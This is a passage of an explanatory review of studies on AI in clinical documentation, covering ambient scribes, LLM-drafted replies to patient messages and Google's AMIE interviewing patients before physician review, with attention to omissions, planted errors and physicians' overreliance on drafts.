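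The clinicians heard the same audio as the scribes and did not see the patients, so they had no extra visual cues. The gap therefore measures what the scribes lost between the recording and the note. Some of that loss was probably mishearing, because the gap was wider in visits with background noise or masks. A clinic could reduce mishearing with a better microphone or a quieter room.

The comparison somewhat favors the clinicians, since they wrote their notes with no patients waiting. It also tested unedited drafts, whereas a doctor is supposed to have corrected the note in a real chart. The averages cover 11 products that the researchers could not name, so a hospital can't tell whether its own scribe was among the better ones.

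Results from live use look more favourable. In a randomised trial by Afshar and colleagues with 66 practitioners, average scores for different aspects of note quality ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5, according to Consultant360. That trial used a different rating scale from the veterans' study, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

### Percentages of what?

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had an LLM write notes from 25 mock primary care consultations. They used 18 combinations of instructions and processing steps for each consultation, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

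| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Error rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Average errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Average major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two percentages have different denominators, which makes omissions look rarer than they are. There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, and more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The 3.45% omission rate is a share of every sentence in the transcript, including greetings and small talk. If only a third of the sentences were clinically relevant, the notes left out about 10% of those. Neither rate measures what the notes lack because nobody said it aloud.

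The averages combine good and bad versions of the system. In one series of experiments, better instructions cut major omissions across the 25 notes from 61 to none. But when the researchers had the LLM extract facts from the transcript before writing the note, it made far more errors of both kinds than a version with structured instructions alone. A supplier's software update could therefore change what a clinic's notes leave out, even if the doctors change nothing about how they work.

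The version with no major omissions may do worse on new patients, because the researchers had repeatedly adjusted it using the same 25 consultations. They also worked for Tortus, which sells a scribe. However, Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that human notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The omission estimate is close to the 3.8 found here, although the methods differed.

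### Time, burnout and edits at UCLA

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) report a two-month trial of scribes in ordinary use at the University of California, Los Angeles. They randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that writing time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds with the AI scribe Nabla, and from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds in the control group. The drop was 23 seconds larger with Nabla. After adjustment, Nabla reduced writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), while another AI scribe, DAX, made no significant difference.

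These figures probably understate how much time a scribe saves when a doctor uses it, because the physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla saved time only in those visits, the average saving of 23 seconds would be about 78 seconds for each note it drafted.

The preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports that physicians' burnout scores improved by about 7% with either scribe. Burnout was a secondary outcome, and the physicians knew which group they were in. The trial recruited them through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders, so many had presumably hoped for a scribe.

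In surveys, physicians said the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. A wrong pronoun could record a husband's heart attack as his wife's. The physicians reported one mild safety event. As in the Stanford pilot, they could report only the omissions they noticed.

Editing a draft may also involve less thought than writing a note. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual visits in two Massachusetts hospital systems. Notes drafted by AI scribes described more psychiatric symptoms than notes written with a human scribe or no scribe. Yet in visits with an AI scribe, the odds that the doctor made a referral, recorded a new psychiatric diagnosis or prescribed an antidepressant were 17% lower than in visits without a scribe during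 the same period (odds ratio 0.83, 0.72 to 0.95). With human scribes, the odds were about the same as without a scribe (odds ratio 0.97).

Doctors may act less often on symptoms they haven't written down themselves, although the human scribes also spared them the writing, which counts against that explanation. Doctors and patients also chose whether to use the AI scribe. If patients in serious distress refused the recording more often, fewer of the recorded visits would have needed treatment. Whichever explanation is right, a later reader may find symptoms in the note without a plan and be unable to tell whether the doctor dismissed or overlooked them.

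### When another LLM reads the note

The note may next go to an LLM that writes a discharge summary. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, a study led by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested how AI-written text affects such an LLM. The study used the records of 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a database that predates LLM documentation.

In one experiment, the researchers inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into each record, as might happen when scribes and chart summaries accumulate. When these made up half of the record, another LLM rated the final summary's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale than when the same amount of text had been copied from human notes. The final summaries were also longer and contained more claims that were absent from the clinician's own summary. Having an LLM reword the copied notes had almost no effect, so the cause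 was the content of the AI summaries, not their style.

The effect was modest, about half the usual variation between two summaries by the same model. It could still matter for AI scribes, because they too seem to add text to the record. Adrian Wong's *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (2026) summarises a study that found longer notes and modest time savings.

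#### A diagnosis that nobody suspected

The other experiment was about diagnoses a doctor would have left out of the notes. Suppose Mrs Hall asks whether she could have lung cancer like her sister, and the doctor says it's very unlikely. A scribe might write "lung cancer considered, thought unlikely", which makes a reassuring answer look like part of the doctor's reasoning.

To imitate this, the researchers used the method described in the previous section. They had an LLM reword one passage in each record, then add a diagnosis to that passage, presented as a possibility. They counted the diagnosis as carried over if another LLM mentioned it when summarising the record with the added diagnosis but not when summarising the version that was only reworded.

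With the main model, Gemma-4-26B, the added diagnosis carried over in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. This difference was not statistically significant. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The two models that summarized the original records most accurately also carried over the added diagnosis most often, so using a more accurate model may not solve the problem.

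The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, as the researchers had instructed the models to do. Anyone checking a summary against the chart would find a note that supported it, and the usual quality scores hardly changed. A reader would need to know what the doctor had said to discover the mistake, and the scribe's supplier may have deleted the recording by then.

Small error rates can add up over a long stay. Suppose a scribe adds an unsupported diagnosis to 2% of notes, a patient has 20 notes, and each added diagnosis has a 24.6% chance of reaching the summary. About 9% of summaries would then contain at least one unsupported diagnosis. The 2% is invented, because the study did not measure how often scribes make this mistake.

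A clinician co-author checked 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automatic evaluation in 22 of them. But the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses unsupported, and most of the others reasonable for the patient. The rates of 24.6% and 16.1% therefore include some diagnoses that a doctor might have wanted to see. Seven of the 14 unsupported diagnoses carried over, but this doesn't show how often carry-over happens, because the researchers chose half of the 24 pairs from cases where the evaluation had found it.

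The artificial edits also limit what the rates show about real notes. About 95% of them used the exact title of a billing code, which clinicians seldom do. When a different LLM added the diagnoses, usually in five or six words instead of 16, the main model carried over only 10.2% of the related ones and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. A diagnosis that a scribe mentions briefly might therefore be carried over less often than the main result suggests. The researchers tested only open-weight models that they could run on their own computers, and they followed each diagnosis through one summary, not through a series in which each summary draws on the last.

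### Looking at the patient instead of the keyboard

Despite these losses, a scribe frees some of the doctor's attention. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that in simulated primary care visits, documentation took up 36.3% of the visit when done by hand and 11.2% with a scribe. That would free about five minutes of a 20-minute visit. Gordon says she can now make eye contact with her patients, and the physicians in the UCLA trial also felt that scribes helped them engage with their patients.

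*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians in six US health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The clinicians reported giving patients more focused attention, and burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no control group. A larger study compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians and found only modest time savings. One of its researchers, Rebecca Mishuris, said in a statement quoted by RheumNow that these savings were unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout. Not having to type during the conversation might explain some of the rest.

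More attention could also improve the raw case. A doctor who is watching Mrs Hall may see her wince as she climbs onto the couch, and then examine the calf. Whether the next doctor benefits depends on the note as well:

chance that a finding reaches the next reader = chance that the doctor notices it × chance that the signed note includes it

Suppose a doctor who types during the visit notices 50% of such findings and records them all. With a scribe, she notices 70%. If the signed note includes 80% of what she noticed, the next reader receives 56% of the findings, so both of them learn more than before. If the note includes only 60%, the next reader receives 42%, which is less than the typed note would have provided, even though the doctor noticed more.

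Gordon and Boyer both worry that employers will use the saved time to schedule more patients. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a multisite study in which scribes were associated with a modest increase in weekly visits. More appointments could help patients who are waiting for one, but they would leave doctors less time to examine each patient and correct each draft.

None of these studies measured whether doctors with scribes notice more. The UCLA researchers are surveying patients about their visits, according to the ISRCTN trial registry entry *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, but patients can't report a sign that their doctor missed. Researchers could instead test what doctors notice in a simulation where an actor limps slightly and doesn't mention it. They could count how many doctors ask about the leg, with and without a scribe, and how many signed notes include the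 limp.

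## Drafted replies to patients' messages

When a patient writes to the clinic, software can draft a reply before the doctor has read the message, whereas an ambient scribe drafts its note after the doctor has seen the patient. Patients send these messages through a portal, a secure website or app linked to their health record. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite a 157% rise in portal messages during the COVID-19 pandemic and describe the messages as a leading factor in clinicians' burnout.

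### From the message to a finished answer

Stanford's 2023 pilot, which Garcia and colleagues studied, used a tool built into Epic's record system:

1. The patient sends a message. The system skips those with attachments, those not in English and those sent on the patient's behalf.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorts the message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork.
3. GPT-4 receives the message, instructions for that category, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the last clinic note. It writes a reply.
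4. The clinician opens the message, sees the draft, and clicks to start from either the draft or a blank reply.

A similar tool at the University of California, San Diego, took 55 seconds on average to produce a draft (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*), so a doctor who checks her inbox between appointments will usually find a draft reply already there.

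The model that drafts a reply may receive very little of the patient's record. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025) describes a pilot at Ohio State University in which privacy concerns, cost and technical limits restricted what the hospital sent to the model. For general questions, the model received the patient's age, allergies and future appointments, but not the medication list or recent test results, so it could draft a reply about new nausea without a list of the drugs the patient took.

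The draft also changes the doctor's task. She only has to decide whether the text is acceptable, whereas writing the reply herself would require her to work out what might be wrong and what else she needs to know.

Suppose Mrs Hall had written to her family doctor on her third day of antibiotics to say she was still breathless and her calf had been sore since a long drive. The software might draft a kind reply explaining that antibiotics can take a few days to work, suggesting rest for the calf, and asking her to call if she felt worse. A doctor editing this reasonable-sounding draft could shorten it, correct the tone and send it without considering a blood clot, whereas a doctor writing from scratch might have asked whether the calf was swollen or sent her straight to hospital.

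### Four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch such mistakes. In their simulation, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited AI drafts answering 18 fictional messages. Four drafts contained significant errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a missed case of diabetic ketoacidosis in a child.

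Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening lack of insulin that makes the blood acidic. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, which are also symptoms of a stomach virus. The child in the message had textbook signs of ketoacidosis, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the mistake.

Physicians did about as badly with the other three drafts. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians failed to correct each error adequately, and only one corrected all four. Seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four physicians edited each one but left the error in.

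The clinical omissions were hard to spot from the draft alone, because the advice about stomach viruses may have been good advice for a child who had one. To see the problem, a physician had to go back to the parent's message and reconsider the symptoms. But that can't be the whole explanation, since most physicians also missed the misspelled drug name in the draft itself.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% of the 20 physicians nevertheless found the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one draft containing an error, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent one.

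All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. A hurried doctor working without a draft might also have blamed a virus. The study was small, and more than a fifth of its drafts were faulty. Biro and colleagues suspect that doctors would be less careful if mistakes were rarer, which may also be true of the diagnosis trials with planted errors.

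### Whose answer the patient receives

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, compared replies that doctors wrote on their own with GPT-4 drafts that the same doctors edited. They used GPT-4 to create 100 scenarios in which a patient with cancer asks about a symptom, and an oncologist revised these to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists first replied as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

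The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as education, self-care and instructions to come in. By this measure, the edited drafts differed significantly from the doctors' own replies but not from GPT-4's unedited drafts.

GPT-4's drafts contained more patient education, self-care advice and plans for what to do if things changed. The doctors' own replies more often told the patient to come in, or said what the doctor would do next. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors judged that an unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was.

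The doctors also agreed with one another more when they started from drafts. Cohen's kappa for the content of their replies rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Consistency is a benefit if the draft is right, since a patient's advice shouldn't depend on which doctor opens the message. But the doctors probably agreed partly because they had all adopted GPT-4's assessment. If so, a second doctor's agreement is weak evidence that the advice is correct.

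These results don't prove that the edited replies were worse. A 34-word answer leaves a lot unexplained, and many patients would prefer the longer one. The ten categories were broad, so the test could have missed important edits within them, and the doctors were answering imaginary patients. Still, if the doctors had used the drafts only to express their own judgments more fully, the edited replies should more often have included instructions to come in. Chen and colleagues conclude that physicians may adopt the model's assessment rather than use it to communicate their own.

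### The questions that drafts don't ask

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives an example from a much larger study. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she had constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician's reply asked whether she might be pregnant.

For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural US health system. They used about 144,000 to train models and drew most of their test cases from the rest. The researchers generated the drafts after these exchanges had taken place, and the hospital did not allow them to use their models on live messages. The study therefore shows how the drafts differ from clinicians' replies, but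 it did not test how clinicians respond to drafts.

The drafts came from three small models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The researchers trained another model to label the content of each sentence. This table shows how many replies included each type of content.

| Content | Replies clinicians had really sent | All clinicians' replies in the study | Drafts with basic instructions | Drafts with a list of useful content |
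|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 5% | 36% | 2% | 26% |
| Questions about medication | 2% | 30% | 5% | 13% |
| Medical assessment | 38% | 34% | 89% | 94% |
| Treatment plan | 27% | 19% | 82% | 79% |

Most of the 36% comes from replies that clinicians wrote for the study, so the gap between 36% and 2% probably overstates how much worse the AI is than clinicians at asking about symptoms. The clinicians were paid for those replies, had plenty of time, and filled in a form with a separate box for each type of content, including questions. Only 5% of the replies that clinicians had actually sent to patients asked about symptoms. Some of these clinicians may have phoned or booked an appointment instead, and others may have been in a hurry.

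The difference in assessments and treatment plans is more worrying because it also appears when the models are compared with clinicians' real replies. With basic instructions, the models offered an assessment more than twice as often as the clinicians did, and a treatment plan three times as often. The labelling model made mistakes, but probably too few to explain gaps this large. A reader given a finished explanation has less reason to notice that nobody has asked the patient any questions.

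Better instructions can fix part of this. The researchers also tried Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS on 100 partly synthetic messages. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the drafts matched a clinician's replies in whether they asked about symptoms. The average rose from 0.36 to 0.79 when the prompt listed the kinds of content a good reply might contain. Another clinician's replies scored 0.80. The score reflects only whether a draft asks about symptoms, so a draft that asked the woman with nausea about her diet would score as well as one that asked about pregnancy.

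#### How much editing a draft saves

Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%. To calculate this, they split the clinician's reply into sentences and looked for each one's meaning in the draft. A sentence with no match is an addition the clinician would have to make, and leftover text in the draft is a deletion. The score is:

reduction in edits = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

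Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the commercial models, covered about 43% of what clinicians wrote, and about 20% of its text was usable. At those rates, a clinician who wants to send seven sentences might receive a draft of 15, three of which match. She has to delete 12 sentences and add four. Those 16 edits are 27% fewer than the 22 she would need to delete the whole draft and write all seven sentences herself.

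The 26% comes from an odd comparison. The 22 edits count deleting the whole draft and then writing all seven sentences. If she started with a blank reply, she would only have to write the seven sentences, compared with making 16 edits to the draft. Deleting a sentence takes less effort than writing one, so the draft might still save time, but the 26% doesn't measure time saved over writing a reply from scratch.

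Good drafts could also get low scores. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the estimated reduction was only 24%. Clinicians differ widely in what they would say to the same patient, and much of what they would change in a draft is a matter of preference.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that small edits are easier than writing from scratch, but that a doctor who has to change 75% of a message may spend longer on it. He guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once doctors need to edit less than 30%. In the example above, the clinician would delete 80% of the draft to get the reply she would have written herself. The oncologists in the study by Chen and colleagues, however, shortened the average draft by only nine words. Different models and patients explain some of this difference, but it also suggests that doctors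 save effort by settling for a reply they would not have written.

### Use and time saved in practice

Clinicians at several hospitals leave most drafts unused. The fullest study of this, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), covered more than 55,000 messages at NYU Langone Health between October 2023 and August 2024, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The 75 professionals in the study used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the prompts.

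Starting from a draft shortened response time by about 20 seconds, or 7%. But the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no reply, and the researchers estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the message alone. If a message takes 15 seconds to read, the draft adds about 20 seconds, so reading one unused draft cancels the time saved by using another. With four unused drafts for each one used, a clinician loses time overall if she reads more than a quarter of the unused ones.

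Other hospitals found that drafts saved little or no time. At San Diego, physicians with access to drafts spent 21.8% longer reading (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), and their replies were 17.9% longer. Their writing time did not change significantly. Stanford clinicians used 20% of drafts and saved no time, although their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. That pilot had no comparison group, but the result resembles the later Stanford trial of discharge summaries, where doctors also felt better without saving much time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that a Dutch hospital used more of its drafts (58%), but that responding took about as long in total with a draft (153 seconds) as with a blank reply (157 seconds).

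Most of these figures come from tools from 2023 and 2024, and clinicians may use more of the drafts that newer models write. Patients may also benefit in ways the time logs don't capture. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated AI replies higher than health professionals' replies for empathy and communication style, though the AI replies were longer and harder to read.

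### What low use can hide

Low use is partly reassuring, because clinicians who ignore four drafts in five are not sending whatever the software gives them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

Some of that editing is careful. In one example from San Diego, the AI drafted an offer to prescribe the dose of a drug that the patient's pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the pleasantries but wrote that the dose was fairly high and could not be split. The physician also asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects, a question the AI had left out.

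But a usage rate only counts clicks on a button. If a doctor reads a draft about a stomach virus and then starts a blank reply, she counts as not having used the draft, even if she writes about a stomach virus. The amount of editing is also a poor guide to safety, since some physicians edited the faulty drafts but left the errors in. A hospital could learn more by comparing how often clinicians answering messages about urgent symptoms tell the patient to come in, with and without a draft on the screen.

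Hospitals also want doctors to use the drafts more often, because an unused draft saves no time. Doctors' dislike of the drafts gives patients some protection, but that protection will shrink as the drafts improve. Patients will then be safer only if errors fall faster than doctors' attention does.

In a different design, the doctor could judge the case before the LLM writes anything. She might type "see today, possible clot" and have the LLM turn it into a clear, kind message. The patient would still get most of the benefit, and the doctor would not be given an assessment to adopt. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest prompting clinicians with types of content, such as a reminder to ask about symptoms, instead of finished sentences. Neither idea helps if the patient's message lacks the information the doctor needs. Burdick and his colleagues are working on software that would automate some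 of the follow-up with patients, a step towards the AI interviews in the next section.

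## An AI interviews the patient and a physician reviews the result

When software interviews a patient, it selects the questions, and a physician who reviews the interview later sees only the answers to those questions. A doctor who edits a drafted reply to a patient's message can read everything the patient chose to write, and with an ambient scribe, the clinician in the room still chooses what to ask.

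Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is an LLM system that interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that takes a patient's history but must not give the patient a diagnosis or treatment plan. A physician then reviews its work and decides what to tell the patient.

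### How AMIE chooses its questions

The interview has three phases:

1. Intake: AMIE asks about the main complaint, other symptoms and the patient's medical history. Before each reply, it updates a written summary of what it has learned. It moves on when it knows enough to list some possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.
2. Validation: AMIE revises its list of diagnoses at each turn and asks questions that should help tell them apart. It stops when it is confident or reaches another limit.
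3. Conclusion: AMIE gives the patient a summary, asks for corrections and additions, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

A separate program checks every reply for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary.

In the second phase, a diagnosis that isn't on the list has little influence on the questions AMIE asks. Suppose Mrs Hall tells AMIE about her cough and breathlessness, and it lists only bronchitis (inflamed airways) and pneumonia. The table gives invented figures for how often patients with each condition would answer yes to two questions.

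| Question | Bronchitis | Pneumonia | Blood clot in the lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you had a fever? | 20% | 70% | 15% |
| Is one calf sore or swollen? | 5% | 5% | 40% |

A yes to the first question multiplies the odds of pneumonia over bronchitis by 3.5. A yes to the second, about the calf, leaves them unchanged, so asking it seems pointless. If a clot were on the list, the calf question would be useful, because a yes would multiply the odds of a clot over pneumonia by eight. AMIE writes its questions from a prompt, not from a table like this, but it has just as little reason to ask about the calf if a clot isn't on its list.

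The broad questions in the first phase offer some protection, since a general question about other symptoms might lead the patient to mention the calf before AMIE has a list of possible diagnoses. Doctors also choose questions to test their hypotheses and can miss a diagnosis in the same way.

### The note and the review screen

After the interview, AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (possible diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan. It writes the first two parts from the transcript, then uses those parts and the transcript to write the assessment and plan. Finally, it drafts a message telling the patient what might be wrong and what to do next.

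The reviewing physician sees the full transcript on the left of her screen, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and the message. She then sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Ten physicians helped design this screen, and all wanted access to the conversation. The transcript lets a reviewer check the note against the patient's own words, which she often can't do with a scribe's note once the supplier has deleted the recording. In one case, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could find that mistake by reading the transcript.

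### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians with about five years of practice or less, and with a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each run once with AMIE and once with each human group. The clinicians also had to interview by text, withhold medical advice, and write a note and a message.

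Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who or what had conducted the interview. A third set of physicians rated the results, with access to the transcript, the note before and after editing, and the correct answers for the scenario.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red flag" questions asked | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
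| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Each scenario had ten red flags, which were symptoms that examiners considered important to ask about. AMIE asked about six on average, and the early-career physicians asked about four. Raters also scored AMIE's notes higher for readability, completeness and accuracy. The human groups did better on the objective part of the notes, which AMIE often left empty even when the patient could report a temperature or blood pressure.

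Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because AMIE's notes were longer. Reviewing AMIE's cases still took about 40% less physician time than full consultations by text took in an earlier study. Physicians rarely conduct full consultations by text, so that comparison doesn't show how much time AMIE would save in a clinic.

The researchers, all employees of Google's parent company, say the setup probably underestimates clinicians. The clinicians had no training in this way of working and couldn't see or hear the patient. Withholding advice may have been especially awkward for the physicians, who are used to discussing possible diagnoses as they go. A good clinician also isn't expected to ask about every red flag. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model AMIE ran on, scored the diagnoses, but the physicians who rated them also preferred AMIE's.

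### What the reviewers changed

Across all three groups, reviewers thought about 40% of the sections needed a clinically significant edit. They changed the plan most often, and the history and measurements least. One would expect this from physicians who weren't at the interview, since they can improve a plan from their own knowledge but can't add to a history without asking the patient.

In many of their edits, reviewers added tests or advised more urgent care. They also shortened AMIE's notes, sometimes by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses. That makes a note quicker to read but gives the next doctor less to check.

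The edits did not reliably improve the result. Raters judged that they made AMIE's diagnoses better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. By the same ratings, they improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. This may be partly because AMIE's lists were better to begin with, so they had fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses that an edit could remove. Edits to AMIE's plans tended to improve the advice on follow-up and worsen the choice of tests.

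Raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in half of AMIE's cases. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. Some of these disagreements may have been about style or setting, because nobody had told the reviewers whether the patient was in a family practice or an emergency department. Reviewers may also have added safety advice that the ratings didn't reward. Even so, the study gives little evidence that a physician's review improves a good AI diagnosis.

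#### Did they read the transcript?

The evidence on how closely reviewers read the transcript is indirect. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected invented details. The surest way to find such details is to compare the note with the conversation, but some would also stand out because they contradicted another part of the note or made no medical sense. In later interviews, seven reviewers described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for patients, colleagues and billing staff at once. That strain gives reviewers a reason to skim the transcript, but the review times alone can't show whether anyone did.

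### The question that nobody asked

A physician who carefully reads the whole transcript can still miss a finding that the interview never reached. If a chart summary leaves out Mrs Hall's swollen calf, someone can find it in the notes. But if AMIE never asks about her legs and she doesn't mention them, neither the transcript nor the note contains anything about them. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to think of a clot without knowing about the sore calf that would have suggested it.

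One of the 60 scenarios came close to this. An actor playing a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain said at the start that she had vomited twice. AMIE asked about her meals, bowels, appetite, weight, medication and family, but not what the vomit had looked like. When it gave her a summary and asked whether it had missed anything, she said the vomit had seemed to contain coffee grounds. That can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, and AMIE's assessment treated it as very strong evidence.

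AMIE's closing question therefore worked well. But the actors had instructions to raise concerns, and this patient said she had first thought the coffee grounds came from something she ate. A real patient might have accepted that explanation and not mentioned them. The reviewer would then have read a long, sensible interview about heartburn that left them out.

A transcript at least lets the physician distinguish a "no" from a question that was never asked. AMIE's note also has "N/A" under any standard heading the conversation didn't cover, such as surgical history. She can therefore see when a whole subject is missing, but the note doesn't flag missing details that have no standard heading, such as the appearance of vomit or the size of a calf.

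The reviewers also could not send the patient a single question. They could only send the message or request a whole new consultation, and in interviews they asked for other options, such as calling the patient. They might have made different decisions with those options.

The researchers could count missing questions only because they had a checklist for every scenario. AMIE failed to ask about more than a third of the red flags, but raters thought it had gathered too little information in only 6.7% of cases, or four of the 60 (an appendix to the paper says one). Most of the missing answers were probably unimportant to the decision. A reviewer in a clinic would have no checklist to help her identify the patients for whom they were important.

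### An interview before a visit

A clinician who meets the patient after the AI interview can ask about anything the AI missed. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried this sequence with a newer version of AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched by video call. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, which they could discuss at the visit.

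Staff emailed the clinician the transcript and a summary, including the possible diagnoses but not AMIE's management plan. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who completed both steps. In 16 of these surveys, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the material. The software was separate from the clinic's record system, and some clinicians disliked having to prepare for the same patient twice.

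In the other 44 surveys, clinicians found the material helpful in 75% and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. Ten clinicians said in interviews that visits had moved from gathering information to verifying it, and that patients arrived with clearer accounts of their problems. The physicians who supervised the chats warned that clinicians could rely on AMIE too much or anchor on its diagnoses. The arrangement is AI-first, so, as with the ranked lists, nobody knows what the clinician would have thought without the material.

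This also makes AMIE's accuracy figures harder to interpret. The eventual diagnosis was on its list for 90% of patients and among its first three for 75%. Three physicians determined that diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's output. But in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed it, and the chart often contained only the judgment of a clinician who had been sent AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these 52 cases. The list may have influenced the clinicians, or the complaints may have been easier to diagnose.

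Brodeur and colleagues also examined AMIE's list of diagnoses after each turn. When the final list was right, the list had been better from the first turn and improved with further questions. When the final list was wrong, further questions didn't improve it, yet AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount. The researchers compare this to premature closure in doctors. Difficult cases could produce the same pattern, but either way, a long interview and a confident conclusion are poor evidence that AMIE asked the right questions.

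The supervisors never had to stop a chat. In one case, a supervisor questioned the patient about a possible emergency and ruled it out. A physician who is present can do this at once, but one who reads the transcript later has to contact the patient or wait for the visit.

### Advice at the bottom of the screen

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied a system in regular use at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in the US. K Health's software asks patients an average of 25 questions in five minutes and also draws on their health records. Unlike AMIE, it combines fixed rules with models trained to make specific predictions. It then suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a physician sees the patient by video.

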